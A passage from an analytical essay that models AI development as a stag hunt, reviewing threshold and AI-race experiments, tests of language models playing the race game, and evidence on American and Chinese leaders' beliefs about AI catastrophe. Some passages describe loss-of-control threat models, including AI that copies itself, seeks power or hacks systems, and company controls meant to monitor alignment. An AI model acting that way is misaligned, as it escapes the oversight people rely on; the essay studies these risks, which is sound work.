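- If the loss is equally likely to be €20 or €40, it still averages €30, so nobody holds back.
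- If the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere from €90 to €150, holding back €2 raises the chance of disaster by only 3.3 percentage points. That costs the player €1 on average and saves €2, so everyone holds back.

In the last case, each €2 paid saves the six players €6 in total. They would all be better off if everyone paid €25 to be safe than if everyone paid nothing, but paying nothing is the dominant strategy. Cooperation is stable only when the range of possible thresholds is narrower than €30.

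Barrett and Dannenberg tested for a dividing line of this kind in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*. Their theory predicted that collective action would succeed when uncertainty about the tipping point was small and fail when it was large. The results strongly supported this, and behaviour changed sharply around the line.

*Coordination under threshold uncertainty in a public goods game* reports another experiment, in which every group that knew the threshold reached it. Uncertainty about the threshold generally made groups less successful, especially when players didn't know how likely each possible threshold was. Groups did better if their members signalled early that they would contribute and share the burden fairly.

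Wishful thinking may add to the problem. *On the Provision of Public Goods* (2015) describes earlier studies in which people who were unsure of the size of a shared resource tended to overestimate it and take too much. The incentive to hold back contributions is enough to produce Barrett and Dannenberg's result without this bias.

Players' proposals and pledges also became less reliable guides to what they would pay. In these experiments, proposals, pledges and payments were closely related when players knew the threshold, but when they didn't, they pledged less than they had proposed and then paid less than they had pledged. Still, they seem to have paid more with an uncertain threshold than with none.

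This is a problem for the stag hunt view of AI, separate from the problem of rival beliefs. The threshold in an AI race would be the most capable system that its builders can still control, and nobody knows where that is. Fudenberg and Koh's firms, by contrast, know where the danger begins. The base model leaves out this uncertainty because a state can only race or restrain, and cannot advance one step and then reassess.

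Suppose instead that a government is certain it will lose control at one of the next twenty advances, but thinks each is equally likely to be the fatal one. The first advance carries a risk of only 5%. If each advance were worth as much as victory is in the base model, the government would take ten before the risk of the next reached the switch point of 10%. By then it would have run a 50% chance of catastrophe. A rival with the same beliefs would do the same.

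### A race between two people

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, by Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han, is much closer to the base model. Players recruited online were paired as companies in a technological race. In every round, each player chose between safe development, which moved them one step forward, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and also earned them more immediately. After the fifth round, each round had a 20% chance of being the last. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, or £2, and players who tied split the prize.

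The winner could then suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of this was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen unsafe development, multiplied by a cap of 10%, 60% or 90%. Two players who always chose unsafe development could expect about 61 points each at a 10% cap, 27 at 60% and 7 at 90%, compared with 59 each for two who always chose safe development.

The 340 people who finished the experiment played unsafely about as often under both of the higher caps, 55.8% of the time at 60% and 56.4% at 90%. This contradicted Domingos and Han's prediction that the higher cap would make people play more safely. People who had chosen riskier gambles in an earlier task didn't race more either.

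At 10%, the unsafe share was 64.0%, which suggests some response to risk. But Domingos and Han added the 10% version only after seeing that people weren't behaving as their first model predicted, and about 69% of its players were South African, compared with 23% in the 60% version. When they controlled for nationality and other differences, they found no significant direct effect of the cap from the second round on.

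The rival's last move predicted behaviour much better. A player's odds of choosing unsafe development were about 2.3 times as high after the rival made an unsafe move as after a safe one. The effect in the paper's title, falling behind, was weaker. It was associated with more unsafe play when both players had just played safe, but this result was barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. Domingos and Han looked for all these patterns after their main predictions had failed, and they warn against treating them as causal.

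If governments behave like these players, a rival's visible conduct may influence them more than either side's estimate of the danger. A risky first move by one unworried government would then be very damaging, because its rival might follow however much it feared catastrophe. A government that restrained itself first would also benefit, because people tended to follow safe moves as well.

The comparison with AI is limited because only the winner of the game risked a setback, while the loser kept the earnings from each round. A frightened player could therefore stay safe by letting the other win. A state can't escape a catastrophe that way if its rival's system gets out of control. The experiment tests whether people race less when racing endangers them personally. Even then, most players mixed safe and unsafe moves at every level of risk.

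### The same race between language models

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had language models play the same game against copies of themselves. The table gives the share of unsafe choices at each cap, based on 20 model players per figure.

| Players | 10% cap | 60% cap | 90% cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 64.0% | 55.8% | 56.4% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 83.8% | 70.8% | 62.6% |
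| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 100.0% | 80.1% | 69.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100.0% | 72.3% | 53.9% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 57.7% | 49.6% | 56.7% |
| GPT-5 nano | 12.3% | 15.1% | 14.5% |

The three Gemini models raced less as the cap rose, while the two OpenAI models did not respond steadily. Claude Opus 5, which Pham and colleagues tested separately, came closest to having a switch point. It raced on almost every move at the lowest cap and almost never at the highest.

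Theory predicts a switch like that. Domingos and Han modelled a population in which players copy the strategies that earn most. Pham and colleagues report that, when copying is strong, the model predicts 99% unsafe play at a 10% cap, 98% at 60%, and 2% at 90%. The human figures were far from these predictions, and Domingos and Han could match them better only by making copying weak and behaviour much more random.

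The models' choices are poor evidence about what people or governments would do. Pham and colleagues tested how well one small model, Qwen2.5-7B, understood the game. It stated the rules correctly 97% of the time but calculated expected payoffs correctly only 17% of the time. When they gave it some of the arithmetic, its share of unsafe choices rose from 52% to 61%, though the game was the same.

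Instructions mattered far more. Pham and colleagues told some models how much risk the head of their company was willing to take. Changing the description from the most cautious to the boldest raised unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. An officer who used such models to simulate Beijing or Washington could get almost any answer by describing the leader differently.

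### When only one player is worried

In all these laboratory games, players had the same information about the danger as their rivals. In Milinski's experiment, for example, players who faced a 10% risk never played with those who faced a 90% risk. So none of the games paired a player who believed the risk was 30% with one who believed it was 5%.

A direct test would need two players who share a loss but have been told different odds of it. The experimenter could either tell each player what the other had heard or keep it secret. If the players know each other's odds, the base model predicts that the worried player will race because the other one does. When the odds are secret, even two worried players might race if each thinks the other is probably unworried. Domingos and Han observed players copying their rivals, which makes the first prediction more plausible, but those rivals faced the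 same cap as the players who copied them.

Role-playing exercises allow for more disagreement but much less control. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 43 games of *Intelligence Rising* played between September 2020 and July 2024. Teams represented the United States, China and large technology companies, all trying to build radically transformative AI.

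Three senior facilitators recalled that good outcomes almost always required rivals to coordinate, and that the teams found this hard. By their account, even after teams agreed to slow down and work on safety, they struggled to trust one another, and deception was common. Companies stressed safety when talking to governments but often neglected it internally. Teams frequently stole each other's AI models or the methods behind them. In many games the players split into an American and a Chinese bloc, and the losing bloc used military force to stop the other from deploying its system.

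That last pattern resembles the sabotage that Hendrycks and colleagues expect from frightened rivals. But a war in a tabletop game does no real harm, and players who know the game is about to end have little reason to avoid one. The designers also built *Intelligence Rising* partly to teach people about catastrophic risks from AI, so the players had good reason to think the danger was real within the game, yet many raced anyway. The evidence is the facilitators' recollection, so it can't show how often worried teams held back, or whether more worried teams did so more often.

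### From volunteers to governments

The sums in the laboratory games were small. The whole prize in Domingos and Han's race was £2, and a player who accepted a 90% risk of losing it might be much more careful when a country is at stake. But officials who race could also be less careful, because they risk other people's lives as well as their own and may hope to gain power personally if they win.

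Governments also act on behalf of others. In *Humans choose representatives who enforce cooperation in social dilemmas through extortion* (Milinski, Hilbe and colleagues, 2016), representatives played a game of shared risk for their groups, which could vote them out after each game. People chose representatives who extorted cooperation by giving less than their share and leaving the other side to make up the difference. This can work if the other side is frightened enough to contribute more. If both groups elect such representatives, each representative may wait for the other to give way, even though voters on both sides want to avoid the disaster.

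The largest difference is that experimenters told the players the risk, and the players had little reason to doubt it. A government has to estimate the risk of an AI catastrophe from conflicting advice, some of it from companies that want to build the system. It can also settle on a low estimate because it wants to race. Half of Milinski's groups failed at a 90% risk that nobody disputed, so a government would probably show even less restraint if half the cabinet disbelieved an official warning of 90%.

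## What American decision-makers believe about AI catastrophe

The models give each state a single perceived risk. In the United States, the president and people in Congress, the intelligence agencies and several leading AI companies disagree about how dangerous AI is, so any estimate of the country's perceived risk depends on whose beliefs are counted.

### Whose belief counts as the state's

The beliefs that matter here are those of the people who can change the country's choice between racing and restraint. The country races without any official decision, because private companies are already building the most advanced systems and will continue unless someone stops them. Restraint would take several decisions. One company can slow down alone, but the country keeps racing unless that company's competitors slow down too. Congress can pass a law that binds every company, but the president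 can veto it, and overriding the veto takes two thirds of both houses. The president conducts the negotiations with Beijing, and a formal treaty needs the consent of two thirds of the Senate.

An unworried president can therefore block most kinds of national restraint, while a worried one could achieve only part of it without Congress. Suppose the switch point is 10%, the president puts the risk of catastrophe at 5%, and most of Congress puts it at 30%. The United States will usually act like a state that puts the risk at 5%. If the figures are reversed, the president can open talks and sign an informal agreement. But Congress may refuse to write it into law, and China would have reason to doubt that the agreement would outlast the president's term.

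Advisers matter because they tell the president how large the danger is and what the country would have to give up to reduce it. One example comes from an unsigned blog post, *artificial intelligence policy* (2026), which is weak evidence on its own. It says the White House cancelled a signing ceremony in May 2026 after David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar, objected to an order on voluntary review of new models. The final order directed the National Security Agency to develop classified tests of models' hacking abilities. If this account is right, the security agencies are measuring some of the danger, but the public won't see most of what they find.

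### Three attitudes behind the same choice

A government that would race even if its rival held back may deny the danger, accept it but think the prize is worth the risk, or think that its own companies and agencies can manage it at home. The table gives an invented example of each view in the base model, with the worried state from earlier for comparison. Mutual restraint is worth 0 to all four states.

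| Attitude | Assumptions | It races alone | Both race | It restrains alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danger denied | Risk of 1% | +0.90 | −0.09 | −1.08 |
| Danger outweighed by the prize | Risk of 15%, but winning is worth 2 | +0.35 | −0.93 | −2.20 |
| Danger manageable at home | Risk of 5% if it wins, 50% if its rival wins | +0.50 | −2.25 | −5.00 |
| Worried | Risk of 30% | −2.00 | −2.70 | −3.40 |

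All four governments in the table would race if their rival did. Only the worried one would hold back if it were sure its rival would too. Since China is still building advanced AI, the United States would be racing whichever row described it.

American politicians usually explain their refusal to slow down by pointing to China. That explanation is also consistent with every row, because a government that denies the danger fears only losing, while a worried government may fear losing so much that it needs a great deal of trust before it holds back.

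These attitudes need different remedies. Evidence that AI can escape control might persuade a government that denies the danger, but not one that already accepts a 15% risk for the sake of the prize. A government that trusts its own engineers would need evidence about American systems in particular.

### What the White House has said

The administration at first talked mainly about AI's opportunities. In February 2025 Vice President JD Vance told an AI summit in Paris that he had come to discuss AI opportunity rather than AI safety. The AI Action Plan, which the White House published that July, called for the United States to win a race for global dominance. It also called for research into controlling advanced AI systems, because even their developers poorly understand how they work, which makes them hard to rely on in defence.

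Vance sounded more like the leader of a worried state in May 2025, when the columnist Ross Douthat asked him whether the United States could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause too.

Trump's remarks in September 2026 were much closer to denial. When reporters asked whether he had concerns about AI causing human extinction, he said, "No, I don't have any," according to Business Standard's *Trump brushes aside warnings that AI could lead to human extinction*. He worried instead that the United States would be in a very bad position if it didn't "win AI". He put the American lead over China at about a year.

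Two days later Dario Amodei published his call for slower development. Business Today's *'Whoever wins AI, wins'* reports that Trump replied that critics were raising "things that won't happen". On 14 September he wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only "guardrail" AI needs* (Scribner, 2026) counts this as the third time in three days that he had pushed back against calls for regulation. He dismissed the idea of AI taking over the world as "a hoax" in a call to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who was on stage at a conference in Los Angeles.

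Taken literally, these statements imply that Trump thinks the risk is far below 10%. But he might have made them even if he were privately worried, so they are better evidence of what he intends to do than of what he believes. He has a reason to reassure investors, who have a lot of money in AI. The Daily Beast's *Routed Trump Delivers Bizarre Lecture to ‘Foolish’ Leaders* describes how world stock markets fell in November on fears that a Democratic Congress would slow the industry. He also has a reason to look calm before he bargains with Xi Jinping, since the less worried side can demand more for its restraint.

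EURweb's *Trump Says He's the AI Guardrail* reports that Trump also thinks Washington already has enough regulatory and criminal powers to use against AI companies when necessary. Someone who believes this may see a danger and consider it manageable.

Trump moved further in that direction in November, after the Democrats won the midterm elections. He told CBS that the risks of AI were manageable and that he didn't "mind guardrails", and he offered to work with Democrats on safeguards, according to Financial Express' *'China has no guardrails'*. He still opposed any rules that would put the United States well behind China. Hindustan Times' *‘AI almost completely good, but won't allow it to be stifled'* quotes his speech to Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on 19 November, in which he said AI was "almost completely good" but had some bad elements that needed careful management. He also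 opposed robust regulation or anything else that would "control or stifle" it.

Events between September and November might have changed his mind, but politics is at least as good an explanation, because the later remarks came right after an election defeat. The two sets of remarks also answered different questions. A person can dismiss extinction as a hoax and still think hacking by AI is a real risk that the government can manage.

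### What the White House has done

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being Trump's preferred name for AI. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* reproduces much of the text. Each company promised four layers of control:

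- Internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they are aligned, meaning that they pursue the aims their developers intend. The controls should also keep models from hacking into systems.
- An internal team that checks whether those controls work.
- An outside auditor or evaluator that checks them independently.
- A committee of independent directors that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

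The signatories added that it might make sense to turn these steps into law later. For now they are voluntary, although Trump has called them "morally binding". The government doesn't appoint the auditors, and the companies haven't agreed on a single way to test models, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* explains. The executive order Trump signed the same day placed no duties on companies either. It directed federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". In *What's In A Name?* (2026), the law firm Arnold & Porter advises most companies that the order will change very little for now.

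Trump then set up a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, and on 4 October he named Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, to lead it. Its members include Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). The choice of an intelligence chief suggests that Trump considers AI a matter of national security, but we can't tell from it whether he is thinking of AI that escapes control or of Chinese competition, since Clayton's agencies would deal with both.

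The task force adopted a charter on 15 October that gave it 120 days, until about mid-February 2027, to settle how the government should handle AI. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) describes the task force's first steps. The task force asked the president's science advisers for a report on AI risk, covering cybersecurity, biosecurity and "model control and accountability". Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary, is to build a system through which companies warn the government early about breaches and hacks. The task force's leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate late notification. They discussed no new laws or rules at the meeting.

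On 3 December the task force and the six companies agreed that the companies would form their internal teams and hire outside auditors by the end of 2026, and have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* quotes the White House as saying the controls should keep models from entering computer systems "in unexpected ways".

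The accord is hard to reconcile with complete denial, because a government that was sure AI would always obey its developers would have no reason to ask for any of this. But it doesn't show that the government is worried enough to restrain itself. Even a government that is only slightly worried should welcome audits that make it safer to race. Suppose the audits halve the risk of catastrophe without slowing anyone down. For a government that puts the risk at 2%, the value of racing alone would rise from 0.80 to 0.90.

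A measure that slowed American AI development would be stronger evidence of what decision-makers believe. The accord's four layers don't limit how capable a model may be or how quickly a company may build it, though an auditor who found a serious problem might cause a delay. Of the three attitudes, the administration's actions best fit the view that the danger is manageable at home.

### Congress

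Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, urged people not to panic after the warnings of September 2026. According to Business Today, he told CNN that Congress couldn't impose a moratorium because China would overtake the United States, and that national security had to be balanced against making sure the models were safe. It's unclear from this remark whether Johnson thinks the prize outweighs the danger or would be willing to stop if he were sure that China would stop.

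Știrile ProTV's *Trump respinge scenariul extincției provocate de AI*, a Romanian report, describes two bills from other members of Congress. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, announced plans in July for the FRONTIER Act, which would set rules for deploying advanced models. In September Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would suspend the development of very advanced AI until the federal government had set safety standards. Trahan said safety researchers were resigning and powerful models were escaping from laboratories while the companies kept racing. Sanders also appeared at an event in Washington with Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser, to urge Congress to move faster.

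The ban would stop American companies whatever China did. In the base model, even a badly frightened state would rather join a race than stay out of it. A supporter of the ban could still be consistent if they thought that a second racer would add to the danger, or that China would follow an American halt. A sponsor might also mainly want to draw attention to the danger, since they risk little by introducing a bill that the president would veto.

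Democrats reportedly plan many more AI bills once they take control of Congress in January 2027, but these plans aren't evidence that voters elected a Congress worried about catastrophe. In Nevada, Texas and Ohio, winning Democrats campaigned against new data centres and for closer regulation of AI, and many voters were uneasy about jobs. A member who puts the risk of catastrophe at zero may still vote to block data centres because they use too much electricity. Enough such votes would slow American AI development even if almost nobody in Congress feared losing control of AI. The models leave this out because in them a state restrains itself only out of fear of catastrophe or of what its rival will do.

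A future president may also think differently. Kamala Harris, the Democratic candidate in 2024, called in September for a slowdown, a federal body to oversee AI and an international agreement that includes China. Barack Obama has called for concrete laws on AI. If a Democrat worried about AI won in 2028, the United States could cross the switch point without new evidence about the danger.

### The companies

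The people who build AI express the most fear. In his September 2026 essay, Amodei listed loss of control as one of the risks that justify slowing down. He wrote that building AI too fast would be reckless, but that not building it could leave it in the hands of authoritarian powers. Sam Altman told employees the same week that OpenAI was considering slowing down and hoped others would too, according to people familiar with his remarks.

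Some of their staff go further. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, saying that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who still works there, agreed and put the risk at more than 10% within the next decade. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, worried that nobody was ready for the consequences of continued rapid progress. Employees who speak in public may be more frightened than their colleagues, so these statements don't show what a typical engineer believes.

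Executives also seem to expect smaller disasters. *The Clause That Can't Fire* (Herbst, 2026) cites an Axios report that leaders of AI companies were privately preparing for a public revolt after a catastrophic event. They thought the most likely event was a cyberattack that cut off banking, the internet, or even power and water. OpenAI said that it prepares for a range of scenarios and treats none as inevitable. Such an attack would be terrible, but the United States would survive it, so expecting one is little evidence of whether these leaders also expect a catastrophe that would ruin both states.

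Sacks has argued that companies worried about their own unreleased models don't need anyone's permission to slow down. KMUW's *Anthropic co-founder says slowing AI is a 'collective action problem'* (2026) reports Jack Clark's response in an interview with NPR. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said without giving details that the company had slowed down several times. But he said one company's restraint would not relieve the pressure on the whole industry.

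In a stag hunt, even worried companies race if they expect their competitors to, which weakens Sacks's point. Washington could solve that problem within the United States by imposing rules on all the companies at once, but that would still leave China. Clark wants the United States to keep its lead by restricting exports of powerful chips, and to hold talks with China as it did with the Soviet Union. He doesn't ask it to stop alone.

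The president has publicly rejected the companies' warnings, and the companies cannot sign a treaty with China themselves. If their beliefs counted as the state's, the United States would probably be a worried state.

### Unworried, or unwilling to slow alone

The public evidence supports two readings of the American government. The first is that it isn't worried about AI catastrophe and would race even if China stopped. The second is that it is worried but won't slow down alone, and that officials play down the danger because they see no safe way to act on it.

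The second reading has some support. Vance gave this reason for doubting that the United States could pause, and Johnson's worry about China is compatible with it. After his November meeting with Xi, Trump told NBC that the two had agreed it was good to have guardrails, at least minimal ones. HuffPost Greece's *Τραμπ* reports that when NBC asked what "minimal" meant, he said they hadn't gone into definitions. A worried government might begin with an agreement this vague while it looked for a deal it could trust.

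Trump's consistent opposition to global supervision of AI is harder to explain on this reading. A government that fears slowing down alone should want outsiders to supervise both countries, because it could then slow down without falling behind. His resistance to regulation at home is weaker evidence of what he believes, since even a government worried about catastrophe would avoid binding only American companies if it distrusted China. He might distrust international bodies and still accept inspections under a direct agreement with Beijing, but he hasn't publicly proposed one.

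The American lead also slightly favours the first reading. If Trump is right that the United States is a year ahead, a worried government could spend some of that time on safety. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, a strong leader's chance of winning falls from 90% to 67% if it alone takes every precaution. If a winner that races has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe, as in that model, and a catastrophe is nine times as bad as victory is good, the leader should take the precautions unless it thinks defeat is more than about four times as bad as victory is good. A worried government would still race if it dreaded a Chinese victory that much, or if it thought its lead was smaller than Trump claims.

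On balance, the president's words and policies make it more likely that the United States is an unworried state, though this judgment rests heavily on one man whose tone changes from month to month. An American offer to halt the most advanced training if China did the same under inspection would be strong evidence against this view, especially if Washington also paid to develop the inspections. It would be strong evidence for the view if the United States refused such an offer from China with credible inspections. If the science advisers' report concludes that loss of control is a serious danger and the administration still seeks no agreement with China, ignorance will no longer explain its policy.

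An official who trusts American engineers but not Chinese ones may rate the race almost as dangerous as an official who worries about AI from either country. To tell them apart, survey researchers would have to ask about American and Chinese systems separately, and then ask what the United States should do if it were certain that China had stopped.

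## What Chinese decision-makers believe about AI catastrophe

Fewer people can decide whether China races than can decide whether the United States does. Xi Jinping leads the Communist Party, the state and the armed forces. No parliament or court can overrule him, and company heads can't defy the party for long. China's perceived risk of AI catastrophe is therefore closer to one man's estimate than America's is.

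Outsiders know less about Xi's views than about Trump's. Trump answers reporters without a script, while Xi mostly reads speeches that officials have drafted and checked. Those speeches show what the leadership has agreed to say about AI, which may differ from what Xi privately thinks.

### What Xi has said

On 25 April 2025 the Politburo, the party's two dozen most senior officials, held its first study session on AI since 2018. At these sessions an outside expert lectures and Xi gives a speech, which state media summarise. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, translated the summary as *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025). In it, Xi warns that AI brings "unprecedented risks and challenges" as well as an unprecedented opportunity. He wanted China to monitor the technology, give early warning of risks and prepare for emergencies.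 Most of the summary, though, is about how China could "win superiority" in AI through basic research, domestic chips and wider use in industry.

Xi was more specific on 30 January 2026, at a session on the industries of the future. The official summary appeared the next day, and CSIS's *At the 24th collective study session of the CCP Politburo* (2026) gives it in Chinese and English. In it, Xi asks officials only to "guard against related risks". The full speech, which the party journal *Qiushi* printed about four months later, names the risks, starting with technology getting out of control (技术失控), followed by ethical lapses and the abuse of data. Xi was discussing industries that included quantum technology, nuclear fusion and AI-driven robots, so he wasn't speaking of AI alone.

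In June the premier, Li Qiang, told a business conference in Dalian that the world could not ignore "increasingly prominent risks of losing control of technology and ethical lapses", according to AFP's *China premier urges AI governance to avoid 'losing control'* (2026). Li named the first two risks on Xi's January list, in the same order, which suggests that the leadership had settled on a formula.

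Xi returned to the subject twice in July. On the 8th he told the country's leading scientists that the "double-edged sword" effect of AI and other frontier technologies was becoming increasingly apparent. The consultancy Trivium China, in *Xi Jinping grows wary of AI risks* (2026), interpreted this as a shift from "might go wrong" to "is going wrong". But the warning came in the last of the speech's six points. The other five dealt with research, industry, young talent, funding and evaluation, according to Tracking People's Daily's *Xi's 6-Point Agenda for China's Science & Technology Advancement*, which translates most of the text.

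On 17 July Xi attended the World AI Conference in Shanghai for the first time and gave a speech. In the official English text, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (Xi, 2026), he asked how people should "get along with thinking machines" and said that AI must always stay under human control. Near the end he called for measures to "forestall loss of control" (防范失控). In *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, a DigiChina forum of specialists hosted at Stanford, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies called this his first known mention of loss of control as a risk specific to AI.

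He has since repeated the point to Trump in person. At the White House in September, he said the two leading AI powers had a responsibility to keep the technology under human control (Moneycontrol Hindi, *‘AI इंसानों के कंट्रोल में रहे’*, 2026). In Shenzhen on 19 November, he asked for closer coordination against AI's safety risks (Global Times, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026).

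### How much "loss of control" covers

失控 (*shikong*), "loss of control", is an everyday word that Chinese speakers use for a skidding car, a riot or an epidemic as readily as for a machine that disobeys its makers. Its counterpart 可控 (*kekong*), "controllable", has appeared in Chinese AI policy for years. Arcesati points out that it can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. In the April 2025 summary, Xi uses two of these senses. He asks for chips and software that are "autonomously controllable", meaning that no foreign government can cut China off from them, and a few paragraphs later for AI itself to be safe, reliable and controllable.

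The phrase "always under human control" is narrower, because it concerns human control of AI rather than China's dependence on its suppliers. But it could still cover a chatbot that gives forbidden political answers, a software agent that deletes a bank's records, a weapon that fires without orders, or a superintelligence that nobody can switch off. Only the last would be a catastrophe as the models define it, so a leader could worry a great deal about the other three and still put p close to zero.

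Arcesati sees one hint that Xi has risks from AI systems themselves in mind. He distinguished "inherent" risks of AI from "secondary" ones, and inherent risks would include flaws in how a model is built. But she doesn't think the speech or other policy signals clearly show that China's leaders fear misaligned AI in the way Western safety researchers do. An essay published the day before the speech in the party's main theory journal suggested a broader idea of human control, in which people keep their own judgment and power in an age of AI.

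### What officials have written down

Government documents describe the extreme case more plainly than Xi does. In September 2024 a national standards committee for cybersecurity issued the AI Safety Governance Framework, a guide to AI risks and possible remedies. The framework warns that a future AI might acquire resources on its own, copy itself, seek power and try to seize control from humans. The 2025 revision made preventing loss of control one of the basic principles. Officials released version 3.0 on 14 September 2026, with an updated classification of risks and new recommendations on safeguards, according to Rediff's *Why China Is Pushing For International AI Governance* (2026).

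AI also appears in the national emergency plan that China revised in February 2025, so ministries are supposed to prepare for AI accidents. In its Global AI Governance Action Plan of July 2025, the government called for risk assessment and shared safety standards, along with more computing infrastructure and faster adoption. China had already warned foreign governments in its 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative that AI brought risks that were hard to foresee.

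These texts show that Chinese officials know the argument that AI could cause a catastrophe, and that nobody senior objected to publishing it. But the texts aren't evidence that anyone thinks a catastrophe is likely. Planners write emergency plans for events they consider unlikely, and an official who put the risk at 1%, far below the base model's switch point, could have written all of these documents.

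Binding rules would be better evidence of worry than anything Xi has said so far, because companies have to pay to comply with them. Xiaomeng Lu of the Eurasia Group, another contributor to the DigiChina forum, writes that China concentrates on the safety of applications and makes only modest demands of foundation models, the large general-purpose systems on which applications run. If AI were to escape control, the danger would most likely come from those models. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium expects more testing before release and stricter limits on what companies may publish, and such rules would be a sign of worry.

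### Scientists who warn, and who hears them

Some of China's best-known computer scientists have openly expressed fear of extreme risks from AI. Andrew Yao, who won the Turing Award, and Zhang Ya-Qin, who founded Tsinghua University's Institute for AI Industry Research, started the International Dialogues on AI Safety with Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell in 2023. At the Beijing meeting in March 2024, Chinese and Western participants agreed that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. This limit is much closer to what restraint means in the models than anything Xi has proposed.

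According to Zhang's institute at Tsinghua, participants at the fifth meeting, in London in April 2026, warned that groups with little technical skill might be able to carry out some state-level cyberattacks within a year. They asked governments to prepare for this together.

Policy scholars sometimes worry about different dangers. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy argues in *Beyond the AI Race* that talk of a race makes both countries less safe. She writes about AI-assisted hacking, dangerous biological knowledge, and above all accidents that one government mistakes for an attack by the other. She doesn't discuss superintelligence. A war that began with a misread malfunction could also ruin both states, but they could guard against it with a hotline and joint exercises, without stopping work on more capable systems. A government advised by people like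 Xiao could therefore be sincerely afraid of AI and still see no reason for a halt.

Nobody outside the leadership knows how much any of these people influence it. Xi wrote Yao a letter in 2024 praising his work in education, but the letter is not evidence that Xi shares his fears. The lecturers at the two Politburo sessions were Zheng Nanning, a professor at Xi'an Jiaotong University, and Yu Xiaohui of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute. State media reported that both made suggestions and that the members listened attentively, but didn't report what the suggestions were.

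The leaders may also know less about the technology than their speeches imply. In his January speech, Xi told officials that they couldn't lead if they understood new fields no better than the blind men who each felt one part of an elephant.

### What the companies want

At least one large Chinese company, Alibaba, says it is aiming for superintelligence. Its chief executive, Eddie Wu, laid out a path to it at the company's cloud conference in September 2025. He said AGI was certain to arrive and would be only a beginning. In his account, AI first learns from human knowledge, then acts in the world with tools to assist people, and finally improves itself until it surpasses humans. Alibaba had already promised to spend at least 380 billion yuan over three years on cloud and AI infrastructure. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, has also said AGI is his company's goal.

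Wu was speaking to customers and investors, who like ambitious plans, so we should discount his speech somewhat. But he publicly described self-improving AI as a business goal, and Beijing has shown no sign of objecting.

Seventeen Chinese companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, signed voluntary commitments in December 2024 to test their models and protect them from theft. The state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory went further in July 2025 and published a framework it wrote with the consultancy Concordia AI. The framework sets "red lines" that no model should cross and "yellow lines" that give early warning. The Future of Life Institute, an American group that campaigns on extreme risks from AI, graded Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai at D or below in its *AI Safety Index* of December 2025. No American company did better than C+, and Meta and xAI also got Ds. The grades depend heavily on what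 companies publish, so a secretive company would do badly even if it were careful.

China's support for open release is harder to reconcile with the idea that Beijing is frightened. Once a company has published a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, nobody can take them back. Yet Moonshot AI launched its powerful Kimi K3 model to coincide with the Shanghai conference, and Xi used his speech there to encourage open source. Schaefer thinks rising costs and growing danger may yet push Chinese companies to keep their best models closed. DigiChina also mentions press reports that China may limit foreign access to its models. Arcesati can't tell whether the officials behind this idea are worried about misaligned AI or about losing Chinese know-how.

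### Worried, practical or looking for influence

One interpretation is that Xi means what he says. He has given the same warning to the Politburo, scientists, foreign dignitaries and the American president, and it has become more specific over time. On this reading, China's leaders are more worried than Washington. Their efforts to build better AI are not evidence against this, because even a worried state races if its rival does.

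This reading does not explain well why China has asked for so little. A worried state should want a limit that binds both sides. In Shanghai, Xi offered developing countries 5,000 training places and help with weather warnings, but he proposed no ceiling on how capable AI may become. He compared AI to a fine horse that should gallop both fast and steadily. Worry also does not explain why the rules for foundation models are still so light, since Beijing could tighten them without anyone else's agreement.

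Other observers think China's leaders see AI mainly as an industrial tool and think little about superintelligence. Xi's priorities support this view. He calls AI a new engine of economic growth, promotes its use across industry through the AI Plus programme, and told Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that innovation would drive the region's prosperity (AFP's *China's Xi calls for greater international cooperation on AI*). Leaders who see AI this way could take "loss of control" to mean a factory accident or a software agent's mistake.

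A government that sees little value in winning a race to superintelligence has little reason to join one. If winning were worth 0.2 in the base model instead of 1, the switch point would fall from 10% to about 2%, and a government that put the risk at 3% would prefer a treaty it trusted. But this restraint could vanish quickly if an American breakthrough convinced Beijing that winning was enormously valuable and its fear of catastrophe didn't grow as fast.

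The official warning about AI seizing control from humans is hard to reconcile with the view that Beijing sees AI as just another industrial technology. Alibaba's plans also fit poorly with this view, unless Beijing regards them as salesmanship.

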